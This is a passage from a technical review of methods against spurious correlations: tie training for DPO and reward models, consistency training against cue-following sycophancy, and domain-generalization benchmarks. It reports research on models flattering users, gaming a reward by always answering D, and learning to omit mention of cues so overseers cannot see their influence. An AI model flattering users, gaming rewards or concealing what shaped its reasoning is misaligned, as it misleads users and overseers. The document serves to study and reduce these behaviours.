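At m = 0 the average loss is 0.69. At m = 2 the loss is 0.13 when the label agrees with the model and 2.13 when it disagrees, which averages 1.13. Favouring the longer answer therefore raises the loss more when the label disagrees than it lowers it when the label agrees, so training pushes the margin towards zero. Because the two answers have the same core features, training can only do this by changing the spurious weights. For small margins, ties act like the squared penalty on matched pairs that Bai and colleagues compared with removing directions.

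Ties have no effect on μ except to dilute it, because their balanced labels average to zero. But they add to Σ in the spurious directions. If a share α of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons and the rest are ties, the equilibrium becomes

$$\big(\alpha\Sigma+(1-\alpha)\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big)\theta=\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\mu$$

This example keeps ρ = 0.6 and β = 1 from the earlier one, but the annotator now gives length the same weight as quality, so preferred answers lead by 0.25 in both. The tied pairs have equal quality and differ by 2 in length. The last column assumes that differences are normally distributed and that the correlation is −0.6 in the new distribution.

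| Training pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Picks the higher-quality answer after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0.31 | 0.31 | 65% |
| 25% ties | 0.44 | 0.10 | 93% |
| 50% ties | 0.47 | 0.04 | 98% |

The weight on quality rises because the model no longer uses length as a partial substitute for quality. Ties also do no harm when the annotator uses only core features, since the solution is then w/β with or without ties.

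Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce spurious weights in general, under an extra assumption that rules out ties which strengthen the combined effect of mean bias and leakage. If the spurious differences are equally spread in all directions, with mean square λ₀ in the comparisons and σ² in the ties, the spurious weights shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

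For the example with 25% ties, the bound is 43%, and the actual figure is 32%.

In DPO, all these weights are changes from the starting model. A margin of zero means training has changed the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, so a chatbot that already favoured flattering answers can keep doing so. Ties can stop DPO from strengthening this bias but do not remove it. A reward model trained from zero weights does not have this problem.

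### Experiments with a network and a language model

In the neural-network experiment, a fixed random network mixed the core and spurious features together, so the reward network did not receive them as separate inputs. When trained on ordinary comparisons, the reward network picked the better option only about 25% of the time after the spurious correlations were reversed, and this hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Making a quarter of the pairs ties made little difference with small training sets, but raised accuracy to about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs.

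Tie training reduced the network's reliance on spurious features but did not eliminate it. The network was about 45 percentage points more accurate on pairs where those features favored the better option than on pairs where they favored the worse one. Without ties, the gap was 70 points.

In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, received descriptions of two invented hotels and chose one for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, including street number, lobby size and number of employees, did not matter but correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's quality in training.

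Each tie was a pair of hotels of nearly equal quality. In *informative* ties, one hotel received the most favourable value of every spurious attribute and the other the least favourable. In *non-informative* ties, these attributes still followed quality, so they differed little between the two hotels. When ties were used, they made up 30% of the training pairs.

| Ties added to 5,000 comparisons | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
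|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Non-informative | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| One in ten informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| All informative | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The extra data that tie-trained models saw does not explain their whole gain, because models trained on informative ties scored ten points higher on the reversed test than models trained on the same number of non-informative ties. In a separate series of runs, making ties only 10% of the training set raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points.

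Some remaining reliance on the spurious attributes could explain why the model trained with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. For example, if a model scores a hotel by its quality plus half of its spurious attributes, attributes that are the exact reverse of quality halve every difference in score but never change which hotel comes first. Random attributes can reverse the order of two similar hotels. The drop from 92.4% to 82.9% when the correlation was removed may therefore be a better sign of the remaining reliance than the 86.7% when it was reversed.

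The hotel labels also had no noise and the correlation was nearly perfect, so the data was very different from ordinary preference data. Thornley and colleagues suggest testing larger models, real data and real failures such as flattery next.

### Who decides that two answers are equally good?

Moya and colleagues acknowledge that exact ties in quality are hard to verify, but they argue that the method only needs the differences in quality to be small compared with the differences in spurious features. In a linear simulation where the ties had a variance of 0.1 in each core feature and 5 in each spurious one, the spurious weights still fell sharply.

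This reply works for random errors, which add a mild penalty on the core weights. Systematic errors are more serious. If a judge unconsciously treats one unit of flattery as worth 0.1 units of quality, they will call two answers equal when one is more flattering by 1 unit and worse by 0.1. Enough of these ties push the model towards scoring such answers equally, and so giving flattery a tenth of the weight it gives quality. Tie training therefore passes on the judge's bias, though it can still remove any reliance on flattery beyond that.

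Careful judges could thus be useful even if hurried ones made most of the comparisons. Annotators might compare thousands of answers quickly, while experts spend an hour on each of a few hundred ties. The model would then be less influenced by features that impress only hurried readers, but features that also misled the experts would still influence it.

Someone who can find nearly equal answers could instead ask a judge which is slightly better and train on that judgment. Thornley and colleagues argue that this is riskier, because spurious features are most likely to sway a judge when the answers are close. If the more flattering answer wins most of these comparisons, training on them increases the weight on flattery. With balanced labels, the judge's leaning does not affect which answer counts as preferred.

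Another option is to collect pairs in which the better answer is less flattering. Each such pair reduces the weight on flattery more than a tie does, but someone must first identify flattery as a possible problem and measure it. Too many of these pairs could also teach the model to avoid agreeing with users, whereas a tie stops changing the model once the margin between the two answers reaches zero.

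Training on ties can reduce a model's reliance on features that nobody has identified, as long as the tied answers differ in those features. Thornley and colleagues suggest asking a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and having people or other models check the result. They have the impression that some companies already let annotators mark answers as equally good but discard these pairs before training.

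### Choosing which ties to use

If a model is already indifferent between two tied answers, training on them changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this fact to train more effectively on a limited number of ties. They first train a model on ordinary comparisons, then use it to score a pool of candidate ties.

Their more thorough score, *influence*, estimates how much adding a tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The gradient of the tie's loss on the spurious weights is

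$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

where d is now the difference in spurious features and m the model's margin. Influence combines this push with the curvature of the DPO loss, which determines how the other weights adjust. Some ties have negative influence, because reducing reliance on one feature can increase it on another. For a fixed number of ties, choosing those with the highest influence is optimal as long as their total weight in training is small.

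Computing influence in a large network takes a lot of computation, so they also propose choosing the ties with the largest margins in either direction. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary comparisons, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5.

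In a linear simulation, the predicted influence of single ties differed from their measured effect by 4.2% overall and had the right sign for 99.8% of ties. Choosing by margin was nearly as good as choosing by influence. Adding 100 ties chosen this way raised accuracy under reversed correlations as much as adding about 300 ties chosen at random.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct showed similar gains on a version of the hotel task and on a task where it had to prefer the safer of two answers. For the second task, the experimenters inserted emojis so that the safer answer usually had more emojis than the other answer in training and fewer in the test.

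| Task, reversed correlation | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | Largest-margin ties needed to beat 750 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

The experimenters made these ties by changing known spurious features of the preferred answer, for instance by removing all its emojis, which almost certainly left its quality unchanged. In a pool of ties judged by people, a large margin could also reflect a real difference in quality that the judges had missed. Choosing ties by margin would then favour these mistaken ties, which teach the model to ignore quality. The paper leaves how to construct reliable ties, and how many to use, to future work.

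### Neutral pairs for reward models

Other researchers have used similar pairs to train reward models. RRM, published by Liu, Xiong and colleagues in 2025, adds pairs without targeting any particular spurious feature. Some of these pairs are neutral, and the reward model learns to give each answer in them a 50% chance of being preferred. Moya and colleagues contrast these soft labels with their own randomly assigned ones. For the same pair, both kinds of label give the same expected loss, because the loss with a soft label of one half is the average of the losses for the two orders, so the important difference between the methods is which pairs they use.

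Pairs that combine answers to different prompts can vary many features at once, which is useful when the spurious features are unknown. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) instead use counterfactual examples that target length. *Selective Tie Learning* points out that both methods keep many added pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute.

Unlike ties, the MMD penalties that Wang, Zhao and colleagues added to reward models don't require anyone to judge that two particular answers are equally good. Neither paper on tie training compares ties with these penalties or with RRM, so it is not known which method would make a reward model least sensitive to length or flattery with the same resources.

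## Training language models to ignore cues in the prompt

*Consistency training* trains a language model to answer a question the same way whether or not the prompt contains a cue. Ties, by contrast, constrain how a model compares two answers to one prompt. A *cue* is text that suggests an answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". Language models often switch to the suggested answer even when they answer correctly without the cue. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

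A program inserts the cue into a prompt and changes nothing else, so the prompts with and without the cue are an exact counterfactual pair, and the model should give the same answer to both. Pres, Li and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that sycophancy is hard to see in a single conversation, where agreeing with the user can look sensible. It becomes clear only when someone compares the answers to both prompts.

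Consistency training uses the model's own response to the question without the cue as the target, so developers don't need to know the correct answers. The method can make a model give the same answer when the cue is present, but it does not directly improve that answer.

### What each method matches

Let x be the plain prompt, x̃ the prompt with the cue, θ₀ the model's original parameters and θ the parameters during training.

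Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the output text. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, sample a response y from the original model on the plain prompt, then train the model to produce it when the cue is present:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

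The suggested answer is chosen at random, so it is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid that answer instead of ignoring the suggestion.

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal state. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to at each token. With $h_{\ell,t}$ for this vector at layer ℓ and token t, the loss is

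$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,\ell,t}(\tilde{x})-h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The average covers only the tokens after the cue, which are the same in both prompts. Matching at all positions made training unstable.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches where the model looks. Each attention head in a language model spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it reads from. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compare these weights A between the two prompts:

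$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\ell,h,t}\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(A^{(\ell,h)}_{\theta_0,t}(x)\,\big\|\,A^{(\ell,h)}_{\theta,t}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here h indexes the heads. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) matches how often the model gives the suggested answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to each prompt and use reinforcement learning with the reward

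$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

T is 1 if a response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise, p is the average of T with the cue, and p_ref is the average without it. If the cue suggests B, and the model chooses B in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without, each cued response that chooses B gets a reward of −0.21 and every other cued response gets +0.14. When the two rates are equal, all rewards are zero.

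RMCT does not constrain the rest of the response, including whether it mentions the cue. In BCT, the target responses come from prompts without a cue, so the model also learns not to mention one. Imran and colleagues found that, when a cue had changed the answer to the suggested one, both of their models mentioned the cue less often after BCT, so a person reading the reasoning would be less likely to notice its influence. RMCT largely avoided this, although it made one model mention the cue type used in training less often.

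Under the looser constraint, a model can also make the two rates equal by always answering D, because the reward contains no term for accuracy and p_ref comes from the model being trained. The other three methods rule out this solution because they take their targets from the frozen original model.

### Early results and on-policy training

Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to ignore cues in which a user suggests an answer. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On new kinds of question, training reduced this difference from 23 to 3 percentage points. For eight other types of cue, such as an irrelevant fact about one option, it reduced the average difference from 43 to 27 points. Training on the model's own answers to prompts without cues reduced that average only to 38 points.

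Irpan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The original model avoided that answer 86.0% of the time. The rate was 89.2% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT, though ACT's gain is small enough to be chance. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1% after BCT and 87.8% after ACT. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, either method raised the rate of avoiding the wrong answer from 67.8% to about 80%. Using answers written by GPT-3.5 as targets made Gemini worse on both measures, so it matters that the model supplies its own targets.

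BCT's targets also stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model in training write a response y to the cued prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original then scores each token as if it had seen only the plain prompt. Training reduces

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

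so the model becomes less likely to write tokens that the frozen copy finds improbable.

Across three open-weight models, on-policy training reduced the share of cued questions on which the model gave the suggested wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the BCT-style version. One of the three, gpt-oss-20b, lost 15 to 35 points on general benchmarks with the BCT-style version but at most about 7 with on-policy training.

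### All four methods on the same data

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (October 2026) compared BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every method used the same 1,213 multiple-choice training questions, with a suggested answer placed before each question. The researchers wrote down their main predictions in advance, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched those predictions.

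The table shows how often a cue for a wrong option made a model choose that option, among questions the model answers correctly without a cue. Results are given first for the type of cue used in training, then for five other types.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
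| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue, and RMCT did best. But on Gemma, RMCT moved partly towards the trivial solution. The trained model answered D on 54% of plain questions, and at higher learning rates it always gave the same answer. A model that favours D seems to resist every cue for another letter. Correcting for this preference mostly removed RMCT's advantage over BCT on the other cues for Gemma, but not for Llama.

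On Gemma, training on the same answers without any cue achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue, so part of BCT's effect there did not come from the constraint. On Llama, the same control made the model follow cues more.

### Correct cues lose influence too

Earlier evaluations of the four methods used only cues that suggested a wrong answer, so they could not show whether training also made a model ignore correct ones. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the model got wrong without a cue both before and after training, then suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training.

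| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is a hard test because the model has to recognise the right answer once someone suggests it.

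A second, easier test measures the influence of wrong cues on questions the model can answer and of correct cues on questions it can't, so a model could do well just by following users' cues when it is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues would have called a method selective if correct cues lost at most half as much influence as wrong cues. Under every method, on both models, correct cues lost more influence than wrong cues.

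### When a cue is evidence

Whether a model should ignore a cue depends on how reliable the cue is. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 40%, B 30%, and C and D 15% each, and a user suggests B. If users are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 84%. If the model had instead given A 97% and the other options 1% each, A would still be the most likely answer after the suggestion, at 87%. If users are right only 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, the suggestion should not change the model's probabilities.

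A model that reasoned this way would violate counterfactual invariance, but it would be more accurate than one that ignored users. Strict invariance removes all of a cue's influence, including the part that its reliability justifies. The word "terrifying" in the earlier film-review example raised the same problem.

Every consistency objective is minimized when the cue has no effect, however reliable the cue is. In Gupta and colleagues' data, only 239 of the 1,213 cues named the correct answer. With four options that is slightly worse than chance, so even training on correct answers would have done little to make the models rely on these cues. BCT also trained the models to ignore some correct cues. For 144 of the 239 correct cues, Gemma gave a different answer without the cue, and BCT trained it to keep that answer.

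Gupta and colleagues tried two other kinds of target for BCT. One sampled each target using the calculation above, assuming cues were right 80% of the time. The other used the answer key to keep the model's own answer if it was correct, replace a wrong answer with the correct one if the cue was right, and drop all other examples. Neither kind of target made either model selective. On Gemma, both preserved more of the influence of correct cues than ordinary BCT did, but also more of the influence of wrong ones.

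The data may be part of the reason, since the first variant assumed cues far more reliable than those in the training set, and the second had few examples in which following a cue was right. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising experiment by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on prompts whose cues were right half the time. Their models still performed as well when the cue was right. This approach requires an answer key, which consistency training was designed not to need.

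### Cues in other positions

Gupta and colleagues also moved the cue to four places in the prompt. The table gives the share of wrong-cue following that each method removed. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong cues more than the original did.

| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
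| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Llama with RMCT was the clearest exception to the decline. Gemma's RMCT figures after the options come mostly from the preference for D.

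Among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often in either position, ACT removed 82% of wrong-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. ACT's weaker effect on cues after the options therefore isn't explained by those cues being stronger to begin with. Wording mattered less than position. When cues came before the options, most phrasings that were absent from training lost about as much influence as familiar ones.

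As with the matched pairs on UrbanCars, the training pairs covered only some of the changes that should not matter. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question so that ACT's loss would cover the whole question, whereas Chua and colleagues had varied the cue's position. When Gupta and colleagues also varied the position for BCT, it worked on cues at the end of the prompt for both models, but on Llama its effect on cues before the question halved.

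Changing the loss also helped, so coverage doesn't explain everything. Another version of BCT trained Gemma only on the response, not the prompt, and used a higher learning rate. It cut Gemma's following of wrong cues at the end of the prompt by 85%, even though every cue in training came at the start. Correct cues still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones.

### The heads that carry cues

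Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Some read the suggested letter, and others pass its effect on. These heads already do this after pretraining, before any instruction tuning.

To test whether consistency training had removed this pathway, they reran the cued prompts that still misled each trained model, but replaced the activations of these heads at the answer position with the values from the plain prompt. This procedure, called *patching*, corrected 60% to 91% of the errors. In the original models, it corrected 82% of errors for Gemma and 65% for Llama, while patching random heads in the same layers never corrected more than 12%.

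Most of the remaining errors involved types of cue that were absent from training, for which we would expect the old pathway to survive. Patching still corrected at least 72% of the errors involving the trained cue, but one method had as few as five such errors. Patching shows that these heads can determine the answer, but the cue may also influence it through other routes.

Copying attention weights from a trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time, indicated where the change was. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the attention heads that carry the cue reproduced roughly half to three quarters of the corrections. Copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. Training therefore seems to reduce what reaches those heads. This test could not locate RMCT's changes, because RMCT also trained other weights.

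The finding qualifies earlier evidence that BCT works differently from methods that match internal states. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT brought them together. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT shifted activations in a different direction from the methods that match internal states. Gupta and colleagues point out that the methods could differ in these ways even if the trained models use the same heads.

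These results come from small models that answered with a single letter, although BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering. Gupta and colleagues cite one result from larger models, in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models trained on BCT-like targets also became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

### Models that already flatter

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They first trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. Many of these models also confirmed wrong answers. Africa and Mani then applied consistency training to these sycophantic models and measured how often they agreed with wrong answers.

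ACT raised this rate by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average, but the direction varied enough between runs that this could be chance. But both methods greatly reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. If a model flatters even without a cue, its own responses are bad training targets. This explanation may be incomplete, because their example of a plain prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with.

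The effect also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training, and testing the model again afterwards even if it is instruction-tuned.

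## How the methods compare on new distributions

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce one of the methods they test. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the others, or choose data that suits it. The gaps between methods usually shrink when researchers test them all with the same network, data and number of tuning attempts.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. Its test suite, DomainBed, trains each method on all but one environment and tests it on the remaining one. The study used 20 random settings per method and test environment and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

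ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the new environments. The best specialised method, CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of a network's features similar across environments, averaged 67.2%. An MMD penalty averaged 66.8% and IRM 66.0%. ERM also beat the best published results for specialised methods, for instance with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, the dataset with four styles of picture. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that earlier gains had come largely from inconsistent evaluation.

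Later results mostly agree. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and beat the specialised methods of its time on DomainBed. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), ERM and IRM both scored 62.2% on PACS with a frozen pretrained network and differed by less than half a point on two other datasets. Some newer methods do better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 85.5% on PACS for Fishr and 86.4% for SAGM, another recent training method, against 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM. Both 2026 papers propose their own methods, but there is no obvious reason for their comparisons to favour one of these older methods over another.

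### Choosing settings without test data

On ColoredMNIST, the result depended on which data Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to choose each method's settings:

| Data for choosing settings | ERM | IRM | MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% | 42.6% |
| Validation images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 63.4% |

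Each figure averages three experiments, one for each possible test environment. In two of them, the training data includes the environment with reversed colours, so colour predicts the label less accurately than shape does, and ERM should learn shape. In the third, ERM should learn colour. The ideal accuracies for ERM are 75%, 75% and 10%, which average 53%. The scores of about 52% in the first row suggest that all three methods still relied on colour in the third experiment.

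IRM came close to the 75% accuracy of a network that always uses shape, but only when its settings were chosen using images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this an invalid way to compare methods, because a developer with labelled images from the test environment could train on them. They argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. Any rule for choosing them has to assume something about how the new data will differ from the old.

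Group labels raise a similar problem, because a method that trains without them may still use them to choose the final network. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by where they need these labels. GroupDRO needs them for training, last-layer retraining needs them only for a smaller validation set, and ERM needs none. But *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used them to choose the final network for every method in its experiments, including those designed to work without them.

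### A reproducibility study with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately made both problems severe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Four of their five tasks were to judge the brightness of a small square (the nuisance was the brightness of the background), whether a person is smiling (the opacity of a watermark), whether a person is blond (gender), and whether tissue contains a tumour (the colour cast of a hospital's images). Each task had two versions with 1,000 images. Every group that broke the correlation had only eight training images and two validation images.

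The fifth dataset contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles and has a naturally occurring spurious correlation between follicle size and maturity. Its smallest group has 93 training images.

Delzer and Bender trained a small image network on each dataset with ERM, then tried to correct it with five methods. Two were GroupDRO and *last-layer retraining*, which refits only the network's final layer on data with groups of equal size. P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the nuisance and removes it, much as Bai and colleagues do with matched pairs. RR-ClArC instead penalises sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true label has not changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

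The first two columns below average the nine dataset versions.

| Correction | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy | Follicles, mean over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 64.7% | 22.3% | 72.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 82.7% |
| GroupDRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 83.9% |

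CFKD's lead is less impressive than it looks. Delzer and Bender had both worked on earlier papers about CFKD, so this was not a fully independent test. In place of a human expert, they used a teacher network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images from the original training set, usually only 32, and in most cases the network already classified all of these correctly. On the follicles, where last-layer retraining had 372 images, it came within about a point of CFKD. CFKD also failed on one version of the tumour dataset, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42% to 36%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

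All the methods except CFKD needed group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, which clusters maps of the pixels that most influenced each decision. This worked well only for the squares. For hair colour it produced no usable groups, and for one version of the smiling task only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, worse than with no correction.

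Having two validation images per rare group also makes it very hard to choose settings. A network that classifies only 40% of a rare group correctly still has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets both right. For one version of the blond task, P-ClArC worked best on test data when it removed the nuisance direction at the sixth layer, but validation results were best at the first layer.

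### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the method that did poorly on 32 reused images. The rationale is that an ERM network trained on Waterbirds learns features of both bird and background, but its final layer gives the background too much weight. Refitting that layer on a small balanced dataset can correct the weights with little computation. The balanced images should be new to the network because, as with reweighting, images it has already memorised produce almost no loss to learn from.

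Some later studies found that last-layer retraining helped even when the retraining data was as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining helped substantially only if its data was better balanced than the original training data. Retraining on data with a given ratio reached about the same worst-group accuracy as ERM trained from the start at that ratio.

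This explains the earlier gains on datasets such as Waterbirds, where researchers had retrained on part of the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. Last-layer retraining therefore has no special tendency to find core features, but it needs balanced data only for a small final step. Hill and colleagues still rank the version with fully balanced groups as the best of its kind. But last-layer retraining does not always help. On MNLI, ERM had higher worst-group accuracy than any version they tried that did not balance the groups.

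The method also cannot recover a core feature that is missing from the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. Training the new classifier on selected features from every layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Reversed and weakened correlations

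Most of the seven datasets in DomainBed could not have shown much benefit from ignoring spurious features. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that only ColoredMNIST was designed around a spurious correlation. The others vary things like the style of the images or where the photos were taken.

The ranking of methods also depends on how much the correlation changes. In ColoredMNIST, shape alone gives 75% accuracy, and colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training. If that agreement drops to 80% in the test, a network that uses only colour is still more accurate than one that uses only shape. At 50% agreement the colour network is 25 points worse, and at 10% it is 65 points worse. On a test with 80% agreement, ERM would therefore score higher than a method that had successfully removed colour.

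In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. On these benchmarks, networks that do better on familiar data generally do better on new data too, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If spurious features were harmful, some networks would do better on familiar data by relying on them, but worse on new data. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives that a useful test requires the spurious correlation to reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise.

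*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and found that specialised methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM did worse than chance once the correlation flipped, but the specialised methods still performed far worse than a network trained without the spurious feature.

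Adding the right training environment can matter more than the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a third training environment to ColoredMNIST. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of its images, all the methods still did badly on the reversed test. When colour disagreed with the label in 80% of its images, their accuracy on the worst environment came much closer to their typical accuracy. This is expected for ERM, because colour's average agreement with the label falls below shape's 75% only in the second case.

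### Fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three standard ways of training a language model further, using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce good answers. DPO, described earlier, learns from pairs of answers, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

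The tasks were school mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a banned word. In either 10% or 90% of the training data, good answers had an irrelevant property, such as containing a date. Other versions restricted the good answers, for example to numbers between 1 and 5.

Raising the spurious correlation from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy. In mathematics, accuracy with DPO and KTO stayed about the same or rose slightly in most cases, and both did better than fine-tuning. In most of the document tasks, fine-tuning did better, with about 40% to 48% correct compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. The largest drop came when the good answer in the affected examples was always "no answer". On two of the three instruction tasks, accuracy was too low throughout to show much.

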